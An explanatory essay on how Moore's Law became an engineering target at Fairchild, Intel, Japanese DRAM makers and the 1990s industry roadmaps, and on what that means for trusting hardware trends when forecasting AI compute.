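# Hardware trends that become engineering targets, and how far to trust them when forecasting AI compute

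## Trends, forecasts and targets

When a company orders its engineers to keep a trend going, the trend may become a better or a worse guide to the future. The best documented case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, stated it in 1965 as a doubling every year and in 1975 as a doubling every two years. It began as an observation with a guess about the next ten years, and later became what Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject calls "a target for Intel and its competitors".

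The question matters for AI because AI forecasts rely on forecasts of compute, the amount of calculation available or used, measured in operations, chips or the electric power the chips draw. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, counts compute trends among the inputs with real predictive signal, on the ground that they follow from hardware economics. AI companies now set compute targets too. If a target changes how a trend behaves, forecasters have to adjust for it, and the direction of the adjustment isn't obvious.

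### What Moore counted, and why more was cheaper

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries a whole electrical circuit, including its wiring. Its most important component is the transistor, an electrically controlled switch. Before chips, workers wired separate transistors, resistors and other parts together by hand on a board. Chipmakers print many circuits at once onto a round silicon wafer, then cut it into chips. A process generation, or node, is a set of machines, materials and recipes for making chips. Each new generation usually prints smaller features than the last. Manufacturers name each generation after a length in nanometres, though that length no longer matches any single feature on the chip.

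*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) argues that as a circuit gets more components, the cost per component falls, reaches a minimum and then rises. It falls at first because a piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether the circuit has five components or twenty. But each added component also adds another possible flaw that could ruin the chip. This lowers the yield, which is the share of chips that work, and the price of the working chips has to cover the defective ones. Moore put the minimum at 50 components in 1965.

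A toy model (not Moore's own) shows how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Let C be the cost of making one chip, n the number of components on it and Y the yield. Each working component costs C / (n × Y). Suppose every added component cuts the yield by the same small proportion, so that Y = e^(−n/50). The cost per component is lowest at 50 components, where it is 5.4 per cent of C. At 10 components it is about 12 per cent, because the chip's cost is spread over too few components, and at 150 it is about 13 per cent, because too many chips fail. Better manufacturing replaces the 50 in the formula with a larger number, which moves the minimum to larger circuits and lowers it. Moore expected the minimum to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, with each component at a tenth of its 1965 cost.

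Many people reasonably doubted this. Moore later recalled that only 10 to 20 per cent of individual transistors worked. If failures were independent, a chip with eight transistors would work fewer than three times in a million, even at the 20 per cent rate. But failures weren't independent, as Chris Mack, a specialist in printing chips, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*. Flaws take up space and often land at random, so a single flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors. Eight transistors packed onto one chip turned out to work about as often as one transistor alone.

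Moore saw no physical barrier to making nearly every chip work. Packaging cost so much more than silicon that companies had little reason to improve yields, but if they ever had a reason to, he wrote, "Only the engineering effort is needed." His forecast therefore depended on engineering effort from the beginning, years before anyone made it a target.

### Doubling arithmetic

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The easiest way to describe its speed is the doubling time, T. A quantity that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years.

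Moore drew a line through just five points, for the years 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 1975, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the law's origin. Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components. Doubling that every year for ten years gives 64 × 2^10 = 65,536, which is the forecast of about 65,000 components by 1975. Doubling it every two years instead gives 64 × 2^5 = 2,048, so a one-year difference in doubling time changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of 32.

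Moore said the number of components doubled "roughly" every year, and his own figures fit that rate only loosely. He gave 50 components in 1965, 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, which implies a little over four doublings in the first five years and six in the next five. Mack reports that Intel was preparing memory chips with some 32,000 components in 1975, half of what Moore had forecast. Because growth was exponential, that shortfall amounts to one doubling. The number of components doubled nine times in ten years instead of the ten he had expected, or once every 13 months and a little more.

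That is an impressive result for a line through five points, but a good fit to an exponential is no reason by itself to expect the trend to continue. Moore made this point in 1975 with a deliberately silly example, which Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, retells in The Technium's *Was Moore’s Law Inevitable?*. Moore extrapolated the exponential growth in wafer diameter to the year 2000 and got nearly two metres, while the industry actually reached 30 centimetres.

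### One line, four uses

A trend is a regular rate of change fitted to past measurements, such as the line through Moore's five points. A forecast is a claim about future measurements, such as 65,000 components by 1975, and it obliges nobody to do anything. Kelly quotes Moore on a 1964 conference panel where executives made forecasts that no budget at their companies depended on. One forecast that in ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors) a year, another that a single wafer would hold 250,000 of them, and a third that a finished wafer would cost $10. Moore combined the three and found that the whole industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to make. The forecast of 750 million gates, which he had thought the most perceptive, turned out to be much too low, while the forecast of 250,000 per wafer, which he had thought ridiculous, came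 true.

A target is a level or rate that an organisation instructs its people to reach by a set date, with a budget and schedule to match. A roadmap divides the target into dated technical milestones that must be met to stay on the trend. Either a single firm or a whole industry can draw one up. Kelly quotes the historian David Brock as saying that the American chip industry's roadmap of the 1990s "spelled out what needed to be accomplished, and when". A targeted trend is one whose continuation has become a target for the people who produce it.

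A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people act on it. For example, when drivers hear a rumour that petrol will run short, they hurry to fill their tanks and the pumps run dry. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. If a call centre rewards its staff for short calls, calls will get shorter, but some will be short because staff hang up on difficult customers. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI, where developers optimise their systems for benchmarks, the standard tests. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful for comparing systems within two years of release, though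 leaked test questions and real improvements in the systems also contribute.

Both effects can act on the same target at once. People hit the number on schedule because they worked toward it, but by then it no longer measures what it used to.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who call Moore's Law reliable can mean at least three things, and a target acts differently on each.

Forecasts based on a hardware trend have small errors while the trend lasts if the yearly figures stay close to the trend line. A target plausibly helps keep them close. A team that falls behind gets more money and staff, and a team that is ahead has less reason to hurry, so the figures bunch around the scheduled rate.

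Another is a stable metric, one that still represents what the forecaster cares about. A firm told to double the number of components on a chip can shrink the components or make the chip bigger. Mack notes that in 1975 Moore counted both among the sources of past growth. Either method keeps the count on the trend line, but a buyer who wants cheap components may well prefer one to the other.

The remaining sense is a low chance of a break, meaning a lasting change in the rate as distinct from ordinary scatter around it. Small past errors are poor evidence that a break is unlikely. If a quantity has doubled every two years and never strayed more than 10 per cent from its trend line, extending the trend gives a forecast of 32-fold growth over the next ten years. If the doubling time then lengthens to four years after the fourth year, the quantity grows only about 11-fold over the decade, and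 the forecast is nearly three times too high.

A target may make breaks in a trend more likely, or at least harder to foresee. When progress gets more difficult, an organisation that has to meet a target spends more to stay on schedule. The extra spending hides the difficulty from anyone who watches only the trend, until the money runs out or the technology reaches a physical limit. A target could also make breaks less likely, because a firm that knows its targets ten years ahead can start early on the technology it will need next. A targeted trend might therefore have smaller short-term errors than an ordinary one and still be less reliable over ten years, but judging whether it is requires evidence about the particular case.

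### Three views of what targets do

Brock holds that targets steady a trend. The historian Cyrus Mody lays out Brock's reasoning in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, where the law is more like an act of Congress than a law of physics. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and changing one affects the firms that supply its tools and materials and those that handle the steps before and after it. The industry therefore has to plan changes long before the chips that need them exist. Much of the long-range research happens outside the chipmakers, at suppliers, universities and consortia that know only part of each other's work. A shared target lets them all aim at the same date without knowing what the others are doing. Mody adds that even chief executives have little choice but to follow the target, because they believe their rivals have little choice either.

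Most of the people involved agree that Moore's law acted as a target. Moore did, and so did Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named the law and told Kelly's readers that it "is really about people's belief system". Their testimony deserves some weight, but the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore used the law to sell chips and beat competitors, which would make him a less than ideal judge of its effect.

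Kelly argues the opposite, that targets mostly follow trends with other causes, which he places in the materials and in the physics of making things small. His best argument is that some trends began before anyone made them targets. The storage density of magnetic disks began its exponential climb in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and about 50 years before anyone declared a law for disks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated calculations per second per $1,000 back to 1900 and found exponential growth across five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits, though nobody in 1900 was working to a roadmap for it. Kelly also asks why belief, if it drives progress, had not done the same for batteries, which when he wrote (around 2009) had improved far more slowly than chips.

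The timing argument is good evidence that a trend can begin without a target, but weaker evidence that targets add nothing later on. Kelly went looking for exponential trends, and he says that most technical progress is not exponential, so his collection cannot show how often such trends last when nobody pushes them. The battery example shows that belief is not enough, which is consistent with Brock's view. Kelly also holds that only the existence of the curve is beyond human control. He accepts that money and regulation can change the doubling time, which is most of what a forecaster needs to know.

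The remaining view is that targets make a trend's record misleading. Ilkka Tuomi comes closest to this view. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he writes that interpretations of the law have spread from the optimal cost of making chips to processor performance and even social development, often far beyond Moore's original assumptions. Mody goes further and says that people have continually reformulated the law "to preserve its accuracy". If that is right, part of the law's famous record comes from rewording. However, neither of them shows that targets caused the rewording, and the law's popularity alone might explain it.

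The three views are partly compatible, but they lead to different expectations. If Brock is right, scatter should shrink after a target is adopted, and the rate should settle near the target. If Kelly is right, the rate should be much the same before and after. If the record is misleading, recomputing the whole series with one fixed definition should make it less smooth. Testing the first two views requires the date when the target was adopted, and popular accounts are vague about it. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* says only that the prophecy turned into a dictate "at some point".

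Even when we know the date a target was set, we may not be able to tell whether it changed the trend. IBM led the disk drive industry from 1956, and by Kelly's account density grew about 25 per cent a year, doubling in just over three years. In 1990 the company ordered growth of 60 per cent a year, which meant doubling about every 18 months. Growth sped up after the order, but IBM had given it because smaller competitors were already improving faster than its schedule. By the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100 per cent a year, so the 60 per cent target would have been too low as a forecast for those years.

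## Finding out when a trend became a target: Moore's Law at Fairchild and Intel

A forecaster can split the disk record at 1990, when IBM ordered its disk engineers to speed up, but Moore's Law has no such obvious dividing line. The Computer History Museum says Moore's 1975 forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doesn't say when. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* finds that Moore used the law to manage engineers at Fairchild in the 1960s. Moore himself gave a later date. In Schlender's 2002 *Fortune* interview, *How Intel Took Moore's Law from Idea To Ideology*, he said Intel had "really started pushing and driving it" only over the last few generations of chip technology, which points to the 1990s.

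Accounts of when Moore's Law became a target differ by thirty years, which is a large gap for something that happened inside two companies. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as using a trend, because a company can use one without committing itself to any work.

### Reassurance, sales, planning and orders

People at Signetics, another Silicon Valley chipmaker, took the law as reassurance that progress would continue. That belief may persuade someone to stay in the industry or invest in it, but it doesn't give anyone a specific task. If every company had used the law only this way, a forecaster could treat the later data almost as if nobody had heard of the law.

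David House, a senior manager at Intel, used the law as a sales argument. A customer who builds a computer around one company's chip will want better versions later, and a long record of regular doubling makes the promise of them easier to believe. A sales argument commits a company slightly more than reassurance does, since customers can complain if the better chips don't arrive. The law was meant to help sell chips from the beginning. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that in 1965 many customers still wanted to design their own circuits and buy only separate transistors and diodes. He wrote his 1965 article to persuade people that integrated circuits had a future, and he didn't expect his estimate to be precise.

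Leslie Vadasz, who led chip design in Intel's early years, recalled that designers used Moore's Law to plan their chips. It gave them a "transistor budget", the number of transistors they could expect to have when their chip went into production. They needed this number because a chip takes years to design, and they had to decide what to put on it before the factory could make it. For example, if the best current chip holds 100,000 transistors and the next design will take four years, a doubling every two years gives a budget of 400,000.

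Using a trend for planning doesn't oblige anyone to keep it going, but it can create pressure to do so. If the designers have designed a chip with 400,000 transistors and the factory can fit only 300,000, the company can't make the product. The designers will then complain to the process engineers, who develop the manufacturing methods, whether or not a manager has ever given those engineers a target. The trend may gradually become a target in this way without anyone issuing an order that historians could find.

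Under a mandate, managers name the rate, set dates and fund the work. IBM's demand for 60 per cent growth a year was a mandate. Only a mandate fully meets the definition of a target, but a planning aid that several departments depend on may come close in practice.

### What to look for in the files

Speeches and advertisements are poor evidence of how a company used a trend, because a company will talk about the trend in public whether it is working under a mandate or merely finds the trend encouraging. Telling a planning aid from a mandate is important but difficult, and it depends on what managers did inside the company.

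| Evidence | With a planning aid | With a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Managers tell designers what rate to assume | Managers tell process engineers what rate to reach |
| Budgets | Spending follows sales and expected profit | Spending rises when the rate is in danger |
| Schedules | Dates move when the technology is late | Dates stay fixed and engineers change the method |
| A missed goal | Planners redraw the line | Managers pay to get back to the old line |

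None of this evidence is conclusive alone. A manager can give an instruction without having the authority to enforce it. Research budgets grow when sales grow, as chip sales did for decades. A schedule may be just a copy of a forecast. A company's response to a missed goal is better evidence, because a company that spends money to get back on schedule could have lowered the goal for free. But misses are rare, so a historian may have only one or two to study.

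### Fairchild, 1965 to 1968

Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild when he published his forecast, and according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, he instructed his engineers to double the complexity of their circuits every year. If an instruction from the person in charge were enough to make a trend a target, Moore's Law would have been one from about the time he stated it.

But Moore's authority did not extend beyond the laboratory. In *Silicon Genesis*, an interview recorded in March 1995 (Walker, 1996), he describes how hard it was to get the laboratory's inventions into Fairchild's factories. As the production engineers became more competent, they increasingly wanted to redevelop new processes themselves rather than accept them from the laboratory. His worst frustration was with the MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor, on which Intel later built much of its business.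 The laboratory had stable MOS transistors by 1961 or 1962, but Fairchild still wasn't making them successfully when Moore left in 1968.

The products of those years don't look like the result of an enforced mandate either. When Moore later charted the most complex chips on sale, he left 1965 to 1968 blank because he found hardly any that came close to what the technology allowed. The instruction may well have affected what the laboratory attempted, but it's much harder to argue that it kept the industry's products on the trend line.

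### Intel's early practice

Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and Moore organised it to avoid the problem he had at Fairchild. He told Walker that Intel's researchers developed new processes inside the production plant, even though this made manufacturing less efficient. With this arrangement, instructions about the pace of progress could now reach the people who made the chips.

It is less clear whether Moore gave such an instruction in the early years. Lécuyer argues that Moore used the law at both companies to drive new processes and products. But Moore didn't mention the law when he described Intel's first plans to Walker. The company set out to develop three ways of making memory, and in August and September 1969 it released chips that stored 64 and 256 bits. Grove told Schlender that Intel never wrote the law into its mission and "just took it for granted", which sounds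 like he was describing a planning aid. People who take a rate for granted will design products that depend on it, and they may do so for years before anyone has to order engineers to maintain it.

Intel's first clear test came when its products fell short of Moore's 1975 forecast. Moore had concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two, because engineers had run out of clever ways to use the empty space on a chip. But he put the slowdown about five years later in his forecast because he knew Intel was about to sell a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device. A version that stored about 64,000 bits was nearly ready, and the company was working on one with four times the capacity. These chips would have kept the industry doubling every year for a while.

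Then engineers discovered that particles from a chip's packaging could knock out the charges that store data in a memory chip. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive to these particles, and Intel never sold the new memories. Growth in the number of components per chip slowed immediately. Five more years of yearly doubling would have meant 32-fold growth by 1980, while doubling every two years gives less than sixfold growth.

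If Intel had been under a mandate to double every year, we would expect it to have looked urgently for another chip to fill the gap. Moore's account mentions no such effort. He treats the miss as a planner would, as a mistake in his forecast, and says he should have trusted his calculation and drawn the slower line at once. His account is from a conference talk twenty years later, so it is thin evidence of what Intel's managers did at the time. But Moore also adjusted his forecast in 1975 to fit Intel's product plans, whereas a company under a mandate would have adjusted its plans to fit the forecast.

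### The Japanese memory rule

The pressure for a mandate came largely from abroad. By the late 1970s the most commercially important chip was the DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. Each generation of DRAM held four times as much as the one before, and Japanese companies worked to a rule of quadrupling capacity every three years.

The Japanese rule of fourfold growth every three years amounts to a doubling every 18 months, or growth of 59 per cent a year. Moore's 1975 rate of a doubling every two years is 41 per cent a year. Over ten years, the Japanese rule gives about 102-fold growth and Moore's rate gives 32-fold.

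In *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), an interview for *Scientific American*, Moore called his law the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry. He said the industry had previously seemed to move in more or less random directions, which poorly suited the top-down style of Japanese companies. Once they understood the sequence of memory sizes, they could "multiply by four as well as any of us" and knew where to aim. Moore was presumably exaggerating his own part for comic effect, but his explanation makes sense, because a company that is behind needs to know where the leaders will be in three years and can work that out from a regular sequence of products.

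Five Japanese electronics companies did joint research with government support from 1976 to 1979. Japanese companies then brought out the next generation of DRAM, which stored about 64,000 bits, almost two years ahead of most of their American competitors. Most of the American companies had tried to include more advanced technology and had run into delays. In earlier years their delays would have postponed the whole generation, since nobody else could have supplied enough chips, but now Japanese companies took the customers. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up by redesigning their chips in a hurry, at enormous cost.

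In that case companies did pay to get back on the trend line, but competition is enough to explain why. Nobody at Motorola needed to believe in Moore's Law to see that a competitor was already selling the chip Motorola wanted to sell. This weakens the case for crediting the target alone with the pace of those years. A forecaster should record competition separately from targets, because a company may keep a target after its competitors are gone.

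### The order of 1983 and the roadmap of 1985

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore, by then Intel's chief executive, ordered the company in 1983 to match the Japanese rule. Two years later Intel began an internal roadmap. These are the best candidates for when Moore's Law became a mandate at Intel, because the order specified a rate and came from someone with authority over both the laboratories and the factories, and the roadmap added dates.

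In 1975 Moore predicted a doubling about every two years, but in 1983 he demanded one every 18 months because competitors were achieving it. IBM did much the same with its disks seven years later. In both cases managers took the target from their rivals, so a forecaster who assumes that a targeted trend will continue at its old rate may be using the wrong number from the start.

Intel couldn't reach such a rate alone, because it bought its materials and much of its manufacturing equipment from other companies. Lécuyer says this is why Moore and his closest colleagues promoted the law so heavily to the rest of the industry. By the early 1990s they were using shared roadmaps to extend Intel's practice to the whole American industry.

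### How overlapping designs keep a schedule

House gave an example of what keeping to a schedule involves. Designing a new processor took three years and nine months, so a company that worked on one design at a time would bring out a new chip about every four years. House's solution was "pipelining", or starting a new design every two years, whether or not the previous one was finished.

If the company starts designs in months 0, 24, 48 and 72, it finishes them in months 45, 69, 93 and 117. With one design at a time, it would finish the first three in months 45, 90 and 135. Overlapping the designs doesn't make the first chip arrive any sooner, but later chips arrive every 24 months instead of every 45, without any engineer working faster.

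The company does need more engineers. The number of teams it needs is the length of a design divided by the time between starts, rounded up to a whole number. With 45-month designs starting every 24 months, 45 / 24 is about 1.9, so two teams are enough. The team that finishes in month 45 has three months before it starts again in month 48. To bring out a chip every 18 months with designs that took equally long, the company would need three teams, since 45 / 18 = 2.5. Anyone looking for a mandate in a company's records could look for a second or third team hired years before the first team's chip had earned any money.

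Overlapping designs also make the transistor budget far more important. A team that begins in month 24 has to know what the factory will be able to make in month 69. Over those 45 months, the number of transistors grows 3.7-fold if it doubles every two years and 5.7-fold if it doubles every 18 months. If a team plans for the faster rate and gets the slower one, about a third of its design won't fit on the chip. By then another team is already well into a design that relies on the same assumption. Once a company works this way, falling behind the expected rate is expensive even if nobody has called that rate a target.

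A company might overlap its designs just to sell new products more often, so pipelining doesn't prove there was a mandate. How the starting dates are chosen is better evidence. If a design starts on a date set in advance, the company is working to a schedule and will have to find the people and technology to meet it.

### What Moore remembered

Schlender asked Moore whether living up to the law had been an explicit goal when he founded Intel. Moore said it hadn't, and that Intel had moved the technology "at as fast a rate as made sense" and stayed on much the same curve. At least for Intel's early years, this supports Kelly's view that targets mostly follow trends that have other causes.

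It doesn't support that view for the later ones. In the same interview, Moore was amazed that Intel had accelerated the law by a third even though the work had become harder and more expensive. He explained how Intel's "copy exactly" policy, under which each new factory copies the methods of an existing one, brought new technology into full production years sooner and set a faster pace for competitors. By 2002 Moore agreed that Intel was driving the trend, but he disagreed with Lécuyer about when Intel had started to drive it.

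Moore's date for the change is hard to pin down. If "the last few generations" means three or four, and each took two or three years, the law began driving the industry between 1990 and 1996. But Moore also told Schlender that he hadn't been able to say "Moore's Law" until ten or 15 years earlier, between 1987 and 1992. In Bits&Chips, he explained that he became more comfortable with the name as the law came to be something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". Together, the two remarks suggest that the change came in the late 1980s or early 1990s, within a few years of Intel's 1985 roadmap, though this is an inference from casual comments.

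Moore also said in 2005 that he doubted whether anyone had been planning a business around his 1975 forecast, or even paying attention to it. This can be reconciled with Vadasz's transistor budget, because Intel's designers could see for themselves that each generation of chips held more transistors than the last, and could plan on that trend without having read Moore's paper.

Another of Moore's statements conflicts more directly with the archive. He told Gibbs in 1997, "I never said 18 months," but Lécuyer reports that he demanded exactly that pace from Intel employees in 1983. Moore was talking about his published forecasts, and he was right about those. He may not have had the 1983 order in mind, since demanding a rate from employees isn't the same as predicting it in public, or he may have forgotten it after 14 years. Either way, the 1983 record is better evidence of what he told Intel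 than his 1997 statement.

Other people's memories had shifted as well. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, wrote that Moore had revised his rate to a doubling every 18 months in his 1975 paper, and that the law officially meant 18 months, or four times as many circuits every three years. Moore had in fact forecast a slower rate in 1975, by his own account a doubling every two years. Schaller's figure gives the same rate as the Japanese memory rule, but its origin is unclear. People commonly credit it to House, who was talking about chip performance.

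### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Lécuyer had access to Moore's papers and Grove's speeches, both at Stanford. Documents from the time can't be affected by what the law later became, so the 1983 order is stronger evidence than later accounts of it. But a chief executive's papers record what he told engineers to do much more fully than what they did, and Moore's instruction at Fairchild shows how much the two can differ.

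Lécuyer's history relies partly on recollection. He interviewed Vadasz in 2013 and House in 2014, more than four decades after Intel's first chips. By then people had been calling the law the engine of the industry for at least twenty years, so someone who had worked at Intel might naturally remember its use there as more deliberate than it was. The transistor budget is plausible, because designers must have had some number like it, but memory alone is a weak basis for dating it.

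Moore's testimony may err in the other direction, because his long discomfort with the name suggests that he would rather play down his law than boast about it. He also said that "everybody's memory of these things tends to be a little different" when Walker repeated a story that the engineer Ted Hoff had had to talk Intel into making its first microprocessor. Moore said he had gone along with the idea without any trouble.

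Lécuyer's boldest claim is that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and beating competitors. But Moore told Gibbs that he noticed the trend only while writing the 1965 article, and that precision didn't matter to his argument. Later uses of the law, however well documented, can't show what he intended in 1965. Moore himself says that he was trying to win customers over to integrated circuits, so the evidence does support a sales motive. Beyond that, it seems safer to say that he found a regularity, used it in his laboratory almost immediately, and made it a company-wide demand when Japanese competition left Intel little choice.

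### Using a range of dates

The trend became a target at different times in different parts of the industry. Moore's laboratory at Fairchild had an instruction about the trend soon after 1965, but it apparently had little effect on products. Japanese memory makers were aiming at the trend by about the late 1970s. At Intel, the best evidence of a mandate is from 1983 to 1985, and the American industry as a whole followed in the early 1990s. A forecaster has to choose the date that matches the data. The Japanese date matters most for a record of memory chips, and the Intel date matters most for Intel's processors.

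The date when Moore's Law became a target determines how much of the record can test the trend itself. Chips went from a single transistor in 1959 to about 64 components in 1965, which is six doublings. The number of components doubled about nine more times by 1975, and perhaps four more by 1983. If the law was a target from 1965, only the first six doublings happened without anyone being told to produce them, which is not much evidence that the trend could keep going on its own. If it became a target in 1983, there were about 19 such doublings, which is decent evidence.

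The later data are still useful, but they also measure effort. Suppose the company in House's example finds that processors have become harder to design, so that each one takes 60 months instead of 45. Without a target, the company might keep its two teams and release a chip every 30 months. Anyone watching the release dates would see the trend slow down and could infer that something had become more difficult. If the company has a target, it hires a third team and keeps releasing a chip every 24 months, so the added difficulty appears only in its payroll.

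Since the date is uncertain, it makes sense to run the analysis with both the earliest and latest defensible dates. For Intel's processors, those might be 1975, when by Moore's own account forecasts still followed product plans, and 1985, when the company began its roadmap. If the two rates for the untargeted years are about the same, the dispute between Moore and Lécuyer doesn't matter to the forecast. If they differ, the forecast depends on ten years when it's uncertain whether Intel was observing the trend or enforcing it, and the error bars should be wide enough to cover both rates.

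## Measuring what a shared target does to the pace: the chip industry's roadmaps

Intel's 1985 roadmap didn't bind the suppliers Intel depended on. In the early 1990s American chipmakers and their suppliers wrote a joint roadmap, and by the end of the decade the industry had extended it worldwide. Over the same years the time between process generations fell from about three years to about two. This is probably the best test we have of whether a shared target can speed up a trend, though several other things changed too.

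### How the industry wrote its roadmap

The work began at SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers and the US government set up in 1987, when Japanese companies were winning the market. Its fourteen founding members had roughly 80 per cent of American chip manufacturing capacity, and the federal government provided matching funds of $100 million a year (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, *Government as Network Catalyst*, 2019). SEMATECH admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away the Japanese chipmaker NEC, which had a plant in the United States.

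A government advisory committee soon proposed a faster schedule. In April 1991 it gathered nearly 100 people from industry, universities and government to ask whether the country could have a 120-nanometre manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation ahead of the usual forecasts. The group concluded that it could, and called the plan MicroTech 2000. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, recall that people in the industry generally agreed the technology could move faster but questioned whether the faster pace was worth the money.

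The committee was about to close, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, to take over. The association put Moore, by then Intel's chairman, in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, to produce a roadmap that ran to 2007.

They started from a table of overall goals. The columns were process generations, three years apart, and the rows were properties such as the size of the smallest feature on the chip or the number of bits in a memory chip. Memory chips were to grow from 16 million bits in 1992 to 16 billion in 2007, ten doublings in 15 years, the same rate as the Japanese memory rule.

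Eleven working groups then set out what each part of the process would have to achieve. For example, the target cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer in 1998 was $3.80, and the planners allotted 35 per cent of processing costs to lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print the circuit's pattern on the wafer. A company designing a lithography machine for 1998 could calculate that its step should cost no more than about $1.33 per square centimetre. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes the result of such a process as common targets, a set of technical alternatives and milestones for meeting them, and a common path for research.

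The later international editions used colours to show how close the industry was to each goal. White meant manufacturers already had a workable method, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew of one. Engineers called the part of a table where nearly every cell was red the "red brick wall". Researchers could see from the red cells, years in advance, which problems would stop the whole schedule if nobody solved them.

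About 300 people took part in the 1994 revision of the roadmap. They assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years, though Spencer and Seidel report that many experts disputed this. The planners kept the rate because they couldn't agree on a slower one. The experts had mostly extended the old trend and asked what it would take to meet it, so a forecaster in 1994 would have been wrong to treat the roadmap as confirmation from hundreds of experts that Moore's Law would last until 2010.

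The roadmap cost only about $1 million a year to produce, but it affected far larger budgets. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to set priorities for chip research. Competitors who agree on when to introduce new technology would normally worry antitrust authorities, but a 1984 law gave research consortia a partial exemption. After the 1997 edition, the last national one, industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans in producing the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

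### Why companies needed a shared date

A chipmaker can't run a new process without machines that can carry it out, and a toolmaker doesn't want to spend years developing a machine that nobody is ready to buy. Suppose a chipmaker and a toolmaker must each decide now whether to be ready for the next generation in two years or three. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of dollars, with the chipmaker's first.

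| | Toolmaker ready in two years | Toolmaker ready in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker ready in two years | 6, 6 | −2, 3 |
| Chipmaker ready in three years | 3, −2 | 4, 4 |

Both companies do best if both are ready in two years. But if the chipmaker expects the toolmaker to take three, it should also take three, because 4 is better than −2. The same is true for the toolmaker. So without either making a mistake, they can stay on a three-year schedule indefinitely, even though both would prefer the faster one.

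The chipmaker should aim for two years if it thinks the probability p that the toolmaker will be ready is more than two thirds. On average, aiming for two years is worth 6p − 2(1 − p), and aiming for three is worth 3p + 4(1 − p).

That doesn't sound hard to reach, but a real process depends on many suppliers, and a small gain in confidence in each one can change the pace of the whole industry. Suppose the chipmaker needs ten new machines, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being ready. The chance that all ten will be ready is only about 60 per cent, so the chipmaker should wait. If each machine's chance rises to 98 per cent, the chance for all ten rises to about 82 per cent, and the chipmaker should go ahead.

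A roadmap can raise that confidence in two ways. The working groups may find and fix problems that would have made a machine late, or the published date may convince each company that the others are aiming for it. The economist Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, thinks it may be impossible to tell how much each contributed. The difference would matter if companies began to doubt the schedule, because the technical fixes would remain, but a date that worked only because everyone believed in it could suddenly lose its effect.

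### The race to beat the published date

Once suppliers were preparing for a known date, a chipmaker that met it would reach the market at the same time as its competitors. It had to beat that date to charge the higher prices that come with being first.

Suppose two chipmakers each earn 5 (these numbers are invented too) if both introduce a new generation every three years. If only one moves to a two-year schedule, it takes customers from the other and earns 7, while the other earns 1. If both move, each earns 3, because they have to pay for new factories more often and neither has a lead. Each company earns more on the faster schedule whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with less profit than they started with. They could both gain by agreeing to slow down, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

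Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, reports that after William Spencer became SEMATECH's chief executive in 1992, the consortium explicitly aimed to cut the time between generations at its member companies from three years to two. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps still had three-year steps. The 250-nanometre generation, due in 1998, arrived in 1997, and the planners of the 1997 edition decided to keep to two-year steps.

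Chipmakers found it much harder to slow down again. The 1999 roadmap returned to three years between generations, but they introduced the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, two years after the 180-nanometre one. The 2000 edition postponed the slower cycle until after 2005. According to Flamm, companies ignored repeated calls to improve profits by slowing the pace because they feared their rivals would not slow down too.

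According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore and his closest associates set up both the national and the international roadmaps, and the way he and his successors managed them helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Intel also planned to move faster than the shared roadmap. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, uses Intel's product dates to show that it was already introducing a new generation about every two years while most of the industry took three. The shared roadmap probably made this easier because it prepared suppliers for each step, so Intel only had to persuade them to deliver early.

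### Dated forecasts and what happened

The early roadmaps gave dates for each generation, so we can check them against what happened. We take the actual dates of first use from Flamm, and from Intel for the last two generations.

| Generation | MicroTech 2000 (1991) | National roadmap (1994) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm (120 in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |
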